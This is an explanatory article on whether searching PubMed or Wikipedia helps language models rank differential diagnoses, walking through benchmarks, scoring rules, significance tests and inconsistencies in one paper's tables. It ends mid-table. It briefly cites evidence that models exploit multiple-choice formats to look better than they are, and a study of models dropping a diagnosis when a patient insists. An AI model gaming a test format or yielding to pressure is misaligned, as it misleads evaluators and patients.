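# Does retrieving medical knowledge from PubMed or Wikipedia improve differential diagnosis by language models?

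## Differential diagnosis by language model, with and without a search

A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings (symptoms, signs, test results and medical history), ranked from most to least likely. Doctors keep a list because the same findings often fit several diseases. In the consultation that *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes, the patient names a complaint, the doctor asks about other symptoms and past illnesses, and each answer changes the list. At the end, the doctor either orders tests to rule out most of the remaining diseases or goes straight to treatment.

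One of their invented patients shows that a good list can have the right answer well below the top. A 79-year-old woman who smokes and has chronic lung disease comes in with stabbing chest pain, and her symptoms get worse with effort. The list puts unstable angina first at 26%, followed by stable angina, a heart attack, acid reflux, inflammation around the heart and an irregular heartbeat. The correct diagnosis, a spontaneous pneumothorax (collapsed lung), comes last at 6%. Although she has had one before, a doctor who reviewed the case defended the list, saying that a collapsed lung is unusual at her age and that anyone who skipped the questions about her heart would have taken a poor history.

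A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also write such a list. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2024) used a very short prompt in *RareBench*, a test of language models on rare diseases. They told the model that it was a specialist in rare diseases, gave it the patient's symptoms, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line. This is zero-shot prompting, which means that the prompt contains no solved example cases. The model looks nothing up, so its answer depends only on the prompt and its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

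In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches an outside source and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Running the same model on the same patients without the search gives a baseline for judging whether the search helped.

### From findings to passages to a list

*Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives three reasons for adding a search. Developers want more accurate diagnoses, fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements), and a way to update the model's knowledge without the expense of retraining it.

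The retriever is the program that searches a collection, called the knowledge source, and returns short passages of text, such as an abstract or part of an article. Most of the text-based systems that Zhou and colleagues reviewed match passages by meaning. A small auxiliary model turns each passage into a vector, a long row of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The same model turns the query into a vector, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Other systems match words, as an older search engine would.

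Rose, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MEDDxAgent*, went the keyword route. Theirs is the experiment that runs PubMed, Wikipedia and no retrieval on the same patients, so their procedure is worth having in detail:

1. A coordinating model reads the patient's findings, and the provisional list of diseases if there is one, and writes a search request.
2. Another prompt breaks the request into at most three keyword searches.
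3. The searches go either to Wikipedia, which returns concise summaries of the top-ranked pages, or to PubMed, which returns abstracts.
4. The model condenses the results into a short answer to the request, under instructions to stick to topics that appear in them.
5. That digest goes into a new prompt beside the patient's findings, and the model writes its ranked list.

The model that writes the final list therefore works from a summary of the abstracts, so an important detail in an abstract can be lost at step 4.

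Their example is a nine-year-old girl with a whooping cough and shortness of breath that has been getting worse for a few days. The search request is for the symptoms of whooping cough, bronchiolitis and bronchospasm, and the digest describes those three, but she has croup. The search itself worked, but it covered the diseases the model had already suggested, as a keyword search built from a model's own guesses tends to do.

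### PubMed and Wikipedia

PubMed is a free database of biomedical research run by the US National Library of Medicine. It holds more than 40 million citations and abstracts, according to *Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, a review that searched it in March 2026. PubMed doesn't store full articles, but links to them where they are available elsewhere, such as in PubMed Central, a separate archive of over 10 million full texts. Copyright prevents automated reuse of many of those texts, as explained in *The word and the way*, a paper on German medical language models. Rose and colleagues searched only the part of PubMed whose articles have full text available and a license that permits commercial use, and they used only the abstracts.

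An abstract usually reports one study, so someone who searches for croup to learn its signs and symptoms may well find a trial of steroid doses in children already diagnosed with it. But for a disease with only a few dozen known patients, a case report may be the best description available, and PubMed is the place to find it.

A Wikipedia article, by contrast, often covers a single disease, including its symptoms, causes, diagnosis and treatment, and the opening paragraphs describe the typical case in plain language. A 2014 estimate put the English edition at around 25,000 articles on health topics, which include drugs, anatomy and other medical subjects as well as diseases. Volunteers write the articles, and coverage is probably thinner for rarer diseases.

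The case for searching looks strongest for rare diseases. Chen and colleagues estimate that there are over 7,000 of them and that about 300 million people have one. Most doctors have never seen a given rare disease, its findings overlap with those of other diseases, and the average patient waits years for a confirmed diagnosis. Language models plausibly have similar difficulty, because their training text contains little about diseases that few people have written about. A search could add the missing description to the prompt, along with findings published after the model's training text ends, which matter mainly for newly described syndromes.

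There are also reasons to expect a smaller benefit from retrieval. Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts are both common in training text, so for a well-known disease the search may return what the model has already learned. Diagnosis also starts from the findings, but medical writing mostly starts from the disease, so the relevant article is easiest to find for someone who already knows the disease's name.

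### The test patients

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of patients. Rose and colleagues put them all into one format, consisting of a full patient profile (all recorded symptoms and history) and a list of the diseases the model may choose from.

DDXPlus has roughly 1.3 million patients, none of them real. Its 49 diseases all belong with complaints of cough, sore throat or trouble breathing. Fansi Tchango and colleagues generated the patients from a commercial knowledge base that doctors had compiled from over 20,000 medical papers, according to this rule:

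$$p(\text{age}, \text{sex}, \text{region}, d, E) = p(\text{age}, \text{sex}, \text{region}) \times p(d \mid \text{age}, \text{sex}, \text{region}) \times p(E \mid d, \text{age}, \text{sex})$$

Here *d* is the disease and *E* the patient's findings. The program draws a person, then a disease for that person, then findings that go with the disease. Apart from some exceptions written into the knowledge base, it draws each finding independently of the others, so symptoms that tend to occur together in real patients do so less reliably in the simulated ones. The disease rates are also partly artificial. Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised very low rates to 10% and cut very high ones to 100%, because otherwise three common conditions would have accounted for more than half the patients and the rarest would hardly have appeared. A model that relies on real disease rates will therefore somewhat misjudge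 how likely each disease is in these patients.

A rule-based diagnosis program then produced a reference differential for each patient, and the patient stayed in the data only if the drawn disease was on that list. This filter removes some of the least typical cases. In more than 70% of the remaining patients, the true disease comes first on the reference list. The other entries are alternative explanations, not additional illnesses, as *CLIMB* (2026), a later benchmark built on these records, notes.

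A typical DDXPlus patient is a 39-year-old man with a blocked nose, a fever and a sharp pain in his right ear, who is taking or has recently taken an antibiotic for an ear infection. The correct diagnosis is acute otitis media, an infection of the middle ear, and making it should need little help from PubMed. The reference list puts the common cold second and Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mostly in Latin America, third. Chagas disease is an unlikely entry that appears because a program generated the list.

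iCraft-MD contains 140 vignettes, or short written case descriptions, of skin disease. They go back to CRAFT-MD, an evaluation method from Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, took 100 cases from an online question bank and 40 that clinicians had written, and made them interactive: the model starts with age, sex and main complaint and has to ask for the rest. With the full patient profile it gets everything at once. In one case a 61-year-old man has had marks on his hands and forearms for seven months. They neither hurt nor itch. On examination they are pink, ring-shaped plaques with smooth raised borders and small bumps inside. He has localized granuloma annulare, a harmless inflammation of the skin. The vignette comes without a photograph, so whoever wrote "ring-shaped"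 and "smooth raised borders" has already done the looking, which in dermatology is a good part of the work.

RareBench, compiled by Chen and colleagues, has 2,185 real patients with 421 rare diseases for open-ended diagnosis, drawn from public datasets and from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Rose and colleagues used three parts of it: RAMEDIS, a European collection with 624 patients; MME, a Canadian one with 40; and cases from the Beijing hospital. Many of the patients are described only by a list of findings in standard medical vocabulary, without age, sex or a timeline. One such list includes slurred speech, drooling, hand tremor, an abnormal liver, low ceruloplasmin (a protein that carries copper in the blood), high copper in the urine, and a Kayser-Fleischer ring (a brownish ring at the edge of the cornea). This patient has Wilson disease, in which copper builds up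 in the liver and brain. The last three findings are almost enough to identify the disease, and without them the list could fit many neurological disorders.

DDXPlus came with a list of 49 possible answers. The other two datasets had no such list, so Rose and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compile one for each from the patient records, without duplicate names. This gave 394 possible answers for iCraft-MD and 102 for the RareBench subset. Because iCraft-MD has 140 vignettes, at least 254 of its 394 skin conditions serve only as distractors. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, which is not ideal, but every system compared on these patients used the same lists.

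### Lists, open questions and exams

In this literature, "diagnosis" refers to three different tasks. One is picking from a supplied list of candidates. In open-ended diagnosis, the model gets the findings and no candidates. In a multiple-choice exam question, it picks one of usually four options.

Exam questions are by far the most common test, because a computer can mark them, but many do not ask for a diagnosis. One question in MedQA, a standard set of 12,723 questions, describes a 40-year-old woman who sleeps badly, eats little and feels hopeless, and asks which of four drugs would treat her best. Answering it involves recognizing depression, but the drugs listed give a good hint of that diagnosis.

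Johri and colleagues tested models on the same written cases with and without answer choices. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, named the right disease in 82% of cases with four choices and 49% without. Removing the choices can also change which method does better. When Mistral-v2-7b, a small open model, could not ask the patient follow-up questions, its accuracy was slightly higher than when it could if it had four choices, but slightly lower if it had no choices. This reversal is more worrying for research on retrieval than the drop in accuracy, because a gain on exam questions might not carry over to a ranked list of diagnoses. *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* also cites evidence that models can exploit the multiple-choice format and so look better than they are.

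Tests that supply a list of possible diseases are easily confused with tests that ask an open question, because the same patients appear in both. Chen and colleagues let the model name any disease for their 2,185 patients, while Rose and colleagues gave it 102 names to choose from, so the two papers' RareBench scores are not comparable. Ten names picked at random from a list of 49 will include the correct one about a fifth of the time, compared with about one time in forty for a list of 394. List length therefore affects any score based on the correct disease's rank, including its average rank and top-k accuracy (the share of cases with the correct disease among the first k). A supplied list also makes answers easier to score, because the model has to use the exact names on it. With open answers, a person or another model has to decide whether two names mean the same disease.

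The question format also affects what a system can search for. With four options, it can look up all of them. With 102, it can look up the few that seem likely by name. When given only symptoms, such as "hand tremor, drooling, slurred speech", the model has to either guess a disease and look it up or search for the symptoms, which relies on a published abstract mentioning them together.

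## How a ranked list of diagnoses is scored

Scoring a list begins with the place of the correct disease on it, written $r_i$ for patient *i*. The lists in these experiments usually have ten entries, and Rose and colleagues assign rank 11 when the correct disease isn't among them. Two scores follow from the ranks of *N* patients:

$$A_k = \frac{\text{number of patients with } r_i \le k}{N} \qquad\qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

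$A_k$ is the top-k accuracy, which Rose and colleagues label GTPA@k ("ground truth pathology accuracy") in their tables. $\bar{r}$ is the average rank, and lower is better.

The two scores can move separately. Here are five invented patients, with the rank of the correct disease without a search and with two different searches:

| | No search | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
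| Patient 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Patient 4 | 6 | 4 | missing (11) |
| Patient 5 | missing (11) | 7 | missing (11) |
| **Top-1 accuracy** | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| **Top-5 accuracy** | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| **Average rank** | 4.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Search A moves three patients' diseases up the list, but none of them to the top, so top-1 accuracy stays at 40% while the average rank improves from 4.4 to 3.0. Search B raises top-1 accuracy to 60%, but the average rank gets worse because patient 3's disease moves up two places and patient 4's drops five. Search B is therefore better for someone who acts only on the first diagnosis, while search A is better for a doctor who reads the whole list and orders tests from it.

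In the average rank, a disease missing from the list of ten counts as rank 11. Dropping from tenth place to missing therefore adds one to a disease's rank, just as dropping from first to second does, although leaving the disease out probably matters more to a doctor reading the whole list. Rank 11 is also the mildest penalty that still places a missing disease below the listed ones. A disease that the model would have put twelfth gets the same rank as one it would have left out of a list of any length.

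### A check on published figures

When a paper reports both scores for the same patients, they have to fit together. Let $a_1$, $a_3$ and $a_5$ be the shares of patients with the correct disease in the top 1, 3 and 5. A share $a_1$ of the patients then has rank 1 exactly. A further $a_3 - a_1$ has rank 2 or 3, and $a_5 - a_3$ has rank 4 or 5. The remaining $1 - a_5$ has a rank between 6 and 11. Taking the worst rank in each group gives an upper limit:

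$$\bar{r} \le a_1 + 3(a_3 - a_1) + 5(a_5 - a_3) + 11(1 - a_5)$$

The best rank in each group gives a lower limit, with 2, 4 and 6 in place of 3, 5 and 11.

GPT-4o's shares on the DDXPlus patients are 0.69, 0.88 and 0.90, so the upper limit is 0.69 + 0.57 + 0.10 + 1.10 = 2.46 and the lower limit is 1.75. Its published average ranks of 2.21 to 2.27 fall between them. A few other entries in Rose and colleagues' tables lie above their upper limit. Rounding can't explain these, because with 100 patients every share is a whole number of hundredths. In each case, either one of the figures is wrong or the missing diseases got a rank other than 11.

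### How much luck is in a score from 100 patients

Rose and colleagues drew 100 patients at random from each of their three collections, to save money and time. A different hundred would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and measures the luck of the draw by the standard error:

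$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A_k(1 - A_k)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

For a top-1 accuracy of 69% on 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9 points, either way. The result is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 78%.

The average rank is also uncertain, by roughly half a place in either direction for lists like these. Most of that uncertainty comes from the few patients whose disease is missing from the list or near the bottom of it. If one patient's disease drops from first place to missing, the average over a hundred patients changes by 0.10.

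The baseline and the search ran on the same patients, which makes the difference between their scores less uncertain. If each had run on a separate hundred patients, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 13 points either way, and only a huge effect would show. A patient who is hard to diagnose without a search is mostly still hard with one, so much of the chance variation in which patients were sampled affects both scores equally and cancels in the comparison. Miller calls this reduction in noise "free" and recommends computing the difference question by question wherever possible. This method works for ranks as well as for right and wrong answers.

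### Six gains against four losses

Suppose the model gets 65 of 100 patients right both with and without the search, and 25 wrong both times. It gets another 6 right only with the search (gains) and 4 right only without it (losses). Top-1 accuracy is then 69% without the search and 71% with it.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the ten patients whose outcome changed. If the search made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer losses in ten tosses is

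$$\frac{1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210}{2^{10}} = \frac{386}{1024} \approx 0.377$$

If the search were useless, ten changes would still split at least as unevenly as 6 to 4, in one direction or the other, about three times in four. The p-value is therefore about 0.75. The split would have to be at least 9 to 1 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This version of the test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The rate averaged 2%, although the threshold allows 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 210/1024) from the p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For 6 against 4, it gives 0.55, which is still not significant. In one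 of their real examples, with 7 changes one way and 1 the other, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% threshold.

Both tests require each patient's result, but papers mostly report averages. A rise from 69 to 71 correct could come from 2 gains and no losses, or from 20 gains and 18 losses. The averages still limit how small the p-value can be. For a net gain of *d* patients, the exact test's p-value is smallest when there are no losses, and it is then 2 × (1/2)^*d*, which is 0.0625 for five patients and 0.031 for six. On 100 patients, a top-1 difference must therefore be at least 6 points to be significant in the exact test, or 5 points in the mid-p version.

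Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the search. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can rank the same patient's diseases differently on a second run. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The obvious control is to run the baseline twice and count the changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from one model. Averaging over several runs per patient also reduces this random variation. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

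### How many patients it takes

The number of patients needed depends on the size of the gain one hopes to detect and on how many patients change outcome in either direction. Let $\delta$ be the gain and $p_d$ the share who change. A formula that Connor published in 1987, and that the online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses, gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.84\sqrt{p_d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

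The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. If 15% of patients change outcome, with 10% gaining and 5% losing, the true gain is 5 points and *n* is about 470.

By the same formula, if the result again changes for 15% of patients, a study of 100 patients has 80% power to detect a gain of about 11 points or more. To produce a gain that large, searching would have to improve the result for roughly 13 of the 15 affected patients and worsen it for the other 2.

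The 15% is an assumption, and the number of patients needed depends on it. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 310 patients at 10% and about 780 at 25%. DDXPlus can easily supply more patients, but using all 140 iCraft-MD vignettes would only lower the smallest detectable gain to about 9 points.

Testing many combinations can also produce significant results by chance. Two sources, five models and three patient collections make 30 comparisons with a baseline. If searching had no effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag one or two of them on average, so a single good result picked out of a large table deserves some suspicion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about testing every pair of models on a shared set of questions. When *evalci* reanalyzed a public ranking of models with a correction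 for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were no longer significant.

### "No difference found"

A p-value of 0.75 doesn't show that the search does nothing. A low p-value can count against the claim that there is no effect, but a high one doesn't support that claim, because a small experiment can produce a high p-value whether or not the effect is real. Altman and Bland (1995) complained about this misreading in clinical trials in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, and it is still common enough that Halsey (2025) wrote a guide to avoiding it, *Saying 'no' with confidence*.

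The confidence interval is more informative. For 6 gains and 4 losses in 100 patients, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +8. The experiment therefore can't rule out a net gain of eight correct diagnoses per hundred patients, which would make the search well worth using, or a net loss of four, which would be reason to switch it off.

To show that a search makes no meaningful difference, a researcher has to set a margin beforehand for differences too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies inside it. Halsey recommends this method, which is called equivalence testing. With a margin of 3 points and 15% of patients changing outcome, the study would need at least about 640 patients for the 95% interval to fit inside the margin, even if the two scores were identical.

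### When two names mean the same disease

Scoring a ranked list requires a way to tell whether the correct disease is on it. The strictest rule accepts only the exact term, which suits the lists that Rose and colleagues supply. One entry in the DDXPlus list is "Bronchospasm / acute asthma exacerbation", so a model that wrote "asthma attack" would get no credit under this rule. The rule's advantage is that it treats every system alike.

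Without a supplied list, the scorer has to recognize synonyms. One way is to look up each name in a medical thesaurus and compare the entries. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, a study of whether models drop a diagnosis when the patient insists on another. The thesaurus lists "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" under one concept. It has no entry for "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species", so for such names they compared vectors and counted two names as the same diagnosis if their vectors were less than 0.15 apart. Comparing those names letter by letter would have counted rewordings as new diagnoses. On one set of cases, this would have added 22.2 percentage points to the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, appeared to change its diagnosis.

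Matching diagnoses by the distance between their names' vectors also produces errors. Carpal tunnel syndrome is a trapped nerve at the wrist and cubital tunnel syndrome is a trapped nerve at the elbow, yet their names are only 0.115 apart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same condition, but their names are 0.148 apart. Any cutoff that accepts "heart attack" as a match for "myocardial infarction" therefore also accepts carpal tunnel syndrome as a match for cubital tunnel syndrome.

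Scorers also need a rule for names that match nothing. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), a study of rare diseases, mapped names to codes in the Orphanet rare-disease catalog and excluded any name that couldn't be mapped. If the entries below an excluded name then move up, a list that starts with an invented disease scores better than it should.

The third option is to ask a person or another language model whether two names match, and the answer depends heavily on the instructions. For example, if a patient has Hodgkin's lymphoma and a model answers "lymphoma", the answer is wrong under the judge's prompt in *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which rejects a broader category that doesn't identify the disease. The prompt in *CaRT* (2025) gives this same pair as an example of a correct answer, but it rejects the reverse, "Hodgkin's lymphoma" for a patient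 recorded as having lymphoma. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) counts both as matches. Physicians can also be lenient. Those who scored the lists for *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes* accepted any diagnosis close enough to lead to prompt and appropriate treatment.

In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2024) measured how much the score depends on who judges the list. Three chatbots wrote 1,176 lists for published case reports, and both physicians and GPT-4 decided whether each list contained the final diagnosis. The physicians found it in 825 lists (70%) and GPT-4 in 657 (56%), a 14-point difference in top-10 accuracy on the same lists. Two physicians judging independently agreed on 89% of the lists.

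In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), however, specialists and a medical language model both scored lists of diagnoses for 302 difficult hospital cases, and their scores were broadly similar. The paper's figures for GPT-4 still differed from those another team had published for the same 70 cases, which is a good reason not to compare accuracies across papers with different judges.

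Within one experiment, a judge's errors matter less, provided that its error rates are the same for both sets of lists. GPT-4 rejected 23% of the lists that the physicians had marked correct and accepted 6% of those they had marked wrong. With those error rates, a true gain of 5 points from searching would be measured as about 3.6. Errors that depend on wording are more serious, because searching can change the wording. A model that has read several PubMed abstracts may well write "myocardial infarction" where it would otherwise have written "heart attack", and a strict matching rule would then count the change in vocabulary as an improvement in diagnosis.

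## PubMed, Wikipedia and no retrieval on the same patients

Rose and colleagues presented their experiment in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. It tested one part of their full system, MEDDxAgent, which can question a simulated patient, search for medical text and look up similar solved cases. They tested these components separately before combining them. In the search-only test, the model gets the full patient profile, makes one search, and ranks the ten most likely diseases from the supplied list. The baseline prompt contains neither search results nor solved cases.

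They ran this test with five models from 2024. One was GPT-4o, and two were open models from Meta, Llama3.1-70B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The other two, UltraMedical-70B and UltraMedical3.1-8B, are the same sizes, but their developers trained them further on medical questions and conversations.

### Searching for what the model already suspects

The model that writes the search request also gets the list of 49 or 102 possible diseases, with a note that the patient can't have anything else. Given that list and a limit of three keywords, it will mostly choose disease names. For the girl with croup, it searched for whooping cough and two other diseases before any ranking existed.

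A search for "whooping cough" returns text about whooping cough. Some of that text may mention croup as a similar-looking condition, but the digest is less likely to include it, because the model that writes the digest has to give a concise answer to a request about three other diseases. In the girl's first list, whooping cough was at the top and croup was second. Croup probably didn't come from the digest. This example used the full system, so the prompt also contained solved cases, including a four-year-old girl with the same whooping cough and shortness of breath, whose diagnosis was croup.

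The baseline results give a rough idea of how much such a search could achieve if the model looked up the three diseases it considers most likely. Without a search, GPT-4o ranks the correct disease first for 69 of the 100 DDXPlus patients and second or third for another 19. For those 19, the digest might contain a detail that moves the correct disease to the top. For the remaining 12, it would describe only wrong diseases. On RareBench, this would happen for 42 patients, so the search would miss the correct disease most often in the collection where a description of it should be most useful.

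Searching for findings instead of disease names could avoid this problem. A search for "ring-shaped plaques on forearms" might return a disease that the model hadn't considered. The keyword prompt allows such a query but leaves it to the model to write one.

### Results for five models

The table gives all the results for searching alone. Each cell lists the score without a search, then with PubMed, then with Wikipedia. Accuracies are percentages of 100 patients. A dagger marks a baseline that conflicts with another figure in the same paper.

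| Patients | Model | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | GPT-4o | 69 / 69 / 69 | 88 / 88 / 88 | 90 / 90 / 90 | 2.21 / 2.27 / 2.24 |
| | Llama3.1-70B | 54 / 56 / 49 | 74 / 77 / 74 | 78 / 79 / 77 | 3.53 / 3.42 / 3.60 |
| | UltraMedical-70B | 60† / 58 / 58 | 73 / 68 / 68 | 76† / 70 / 70 | 6.55† / 4.63 / 4.38 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 48† / 42 / 43 | 63 / 58 / 58 | 69† / 67 / 67 | 5.25† / 4.50 / 4.56 |
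| | UltraMedical3.1-8B | 33† / 27 / 25 | 48 / 39 / 38 | 51† / 46 / 45 | 6.88† / 6.81 / 6.90 |
| iCraft-MD | GPT-4o | 68 / 68 / 69 | 76 / 77 / 77 | 77 / 79 / 79 | 3.37 / 3.23 / 3.22 |
| | Llama3.1-70B | 40 / 44 / 44 | 56 / 56 / 59 | 64 / 63 / 66 | 4.87 / 4.72 / 4.71 |
| | UltraMedical-70B | 31 / 31 / 31 | 38 / 37 / 38 | 39 / 38 / 39 | 7.01 / 7.08 / 7.01 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 27 / 29 / 29 | 37 / 38 / 38 | 43 / 44 / 44 | 7.02 / 6.93 / 6.93 |
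| | UltraMedical3.1-8B | 27† or 18 / 19 / 18 | 37† or 23 / 24 / 23 | 43† or 25 / 26 / 25 | 7.02† or 8.45 / 8.38 / 8.42 |
| RareBench | GPT-4o | 39† / 45 / 45 | 58 / 60 / 58 | 72 / 72 / 74 | 3.99 / 3.92 / 4.00 |
| | Llama3.1-70B | 39 / 38 / 39 | 59 / 62 / 59 | 77 / 75 / 75 | 4.05 / 3.96 / 4.09 |
| | UltraMedical-70B | 44 / 45 / 44 | 63 / 65 / 64 | 70 / 71 / 70 | 4.47 / 4.20 / 4.25 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 33 / 35 / 36 | 54 / 55 / 52 | 57 / 59 / 67 | 5.45 / 5.33 / 4.80 |
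| | UltraMedical3.1-8B | 22 / 21 / 27 | 35 / 46 / 44 | 42 / 48 / 51 | 7.02 / 6.23 / 6.37 |

GPT-4o's three accuracy scores on DDXPlus are each the same with PubMed, with Wikipedia and without retrieval. The average rank of the correct disease is slightly worse with retrieval, by 0.06 of a place with PubMed. Across the 100 patients, that is six places in total, which could come from just two patients whose diseases dropped from sixth place to ninth. The accuracies would also stay the same if as many patients gained as lost, but since all three scores are identical for both sources, the lists probably hardly changed.

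GPT-4o did a little better on the skin cases when it searched PubMed or Wikipedia. With either source, two more patients had the correct disease in the top five, and the average rank improved from 3.37 to about 3.2.

The largest gain in top-5 accuracy was Llama3.1-8B's on RareBench with Wikipedia, from 57% to 67%. Its average rank also improved, from 5.45 to 4.80. But top-1 accuracy rose by only 3 points and top-3 accuracy fell by 2, so the top-5 gain came from fourth and fifth place, which held the correct disease for 3 patients without retrieval and 15 with it. Moving ten diseases from missing to fourth or fifth place would improve the average rank by almost exactly the same amount. As a single comparison, a net gain of ten patients is significant in the exact McNemar test only if the correct disease dropped out of the top five for no more than five patients. This gain is also the best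 of 30 top-5 comparisons, and with PubMed the same model's top-5 accuracy rose by only 2 points.

The results for UltraMedical3.1-8B on the same patients are more convincing, because both sources improved its top-3 and top-5 accuracy. Top-3 accuracy rose from 35% to 46% with PubMed and 44% with Wikipedia, and top-5 accuracy rose by 6 and 9 points, respectively. Top-1 accuracy fell by a point with PubMed and rose by 5 with Wikipedia. This is the weakest of the five models, so it had the most to gain from a description of a rare disease.

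There are losses too. Llama3.1-70B went from 54% to 49% on DDXPlus with Wikipedia, while PubMed took it to 56%.

### Baselines that disagree

The 15 baselines also appear in a second appendix table, where Rose and colleagues report the effect of adding solved example cases to the prompt. One of its columns covers the models with no examples, which should be the same baseline again. Ten of the 15 match in every score that both tables report. This is how the other five change the top-1 result, in percentage points:

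| Model and patients | Baseline beside the search results | Baseline in the other table | Change with PubMed | Change with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RareBench | 39 | 46 | +6 becomes −1 | +6 becomes −1 |
| UltraMedical-70B, DDXPlus | 60 | 58 | −2 becomes 0 | −2 becomes 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, DDXPlus | 48 | 45 | −6 becomes −3 | −5 becomes −2 |
| UltraMedical3.1-8B, DDXPlus | 33 | 26 | −6 becomes +1 | −8 becomes −1 |
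| UltraMedical3.1-8B, iCraft-MD | 27 (PubMed), 18 (Wikipedia) | 18 | −8 becomes +1 | 0 in both |

The mismatch in GPT-4o's baseline matters most, since anyone looking for evidence that searching helps with rare diseases would start with the best-known model. If the baseline is 39%, both sources add 6 points, which is just enough for significance in the exact test if retrieval lost none of the correct first-place diagnoses. If it is 46%, both sources lower accuracy by a point. The higher figure also appears in the paper's main results, in its full comparison of methods and in the running text. The average rank (3.99) and top-5 accuracy (72%) are the same with either baseline. That would be a strange coincidence if the two figures came from separate runs, because ranking the correct diagnosis first for seven more patients should improve the average rank. One of the two figures is therefore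 probably a mistake. Llama3.1-70B's baseline on these patients is also 39%, though that may be chance.

In all three DDXPlus mismatches, the baseline printed beside the search results equals the fixed few-shot column on all three scores that can be compared. In fixed few-shot prompting, every patient's prompt contains the same five solved cases. This baseline would be the right comparison if the models also saw those cases when they searched, and searching would then have lowered their scores by 2 to 8 points. But the results suggest that the models didn't see the cases when they searched. UltraMedical-70B scores 58% with PubMed, with Wikipedia, and with neither search nor examples, and the other two models' search scores are within 3 points of their scores without examples.

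UltraMedical3.1-8B has two different baselines on iCraft-MD in the same table. The one beside the PubMed results matches Llama3.1-8B's baseline on all four scores.

Some average ranks exceed the maximum possible given the accuracies beside them. UltraMedical-70B's DDXPlus baseline has an average rank of 6.55, but with 60%, 73% and 76% of patients in the top 1, 3 and 5, it can't be above 3.78. Taken at face value, searching improved this model's average rank by about two places, the largest improvement in the table. Compared with the other table's baseline of 4.18, searching made it slightly worse, but the ranks with PubMed (4.63) and Wikipedia (4.38) also exceed their maximum of 4.28. The DDXPlus baselines of the two 8B models exceed their maximums too. For Llama3.1-8B, the other table's baseline is also too high, with an average rank of 9.00 where at most 5.12 is possible.

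All the impossible ranks in these two tables are in the DDXPlus results. Two of them, 15.30 and 16.25, are above 11, the worst rank a patient can get under the stated rule. A harsher penalty for missing diseases in some DDXPlus runs would explain such values, but Rose and colleagues describe no such penalty, and the cause of the mismatches is unknown.

Every top-1 change of 6 points or more in the search results depends on one of the five doubtful baselines. If the other table's figures replace those baselines, the changes across the 30 comparisons (five models, three collections, two sources) range from −5 to +5 points. Top-1 accuracy then rises in 12 comparisons, falls in 8 and stays the same in 10, for an average gain of 0.4 points. None of the individual changes would be significant in the exact test.

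The average change is −0.8 points on DDXPlus, +1.4 on iCraft-MD and +0.7 on RareBench. Top-5 accuracy on RareBench improved more, by 2.6 points on average, but all of that gain came from the two 8B models. Taken together, the three larger models fell by a fraction of a point.

### Is PubMed better than Wikipedia?

Rose and colleagues conclude that PubMed does slightly better overall, especially on RareBench, where they think the diseases call for more complex information. This claim is easier to check, since comparing the two sources doesn't require a baseline:

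| | PubMed better | Wikipedia better | Equal | PubMed's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 15 combinations** | | | | |
| Top-1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | +0.1 points |
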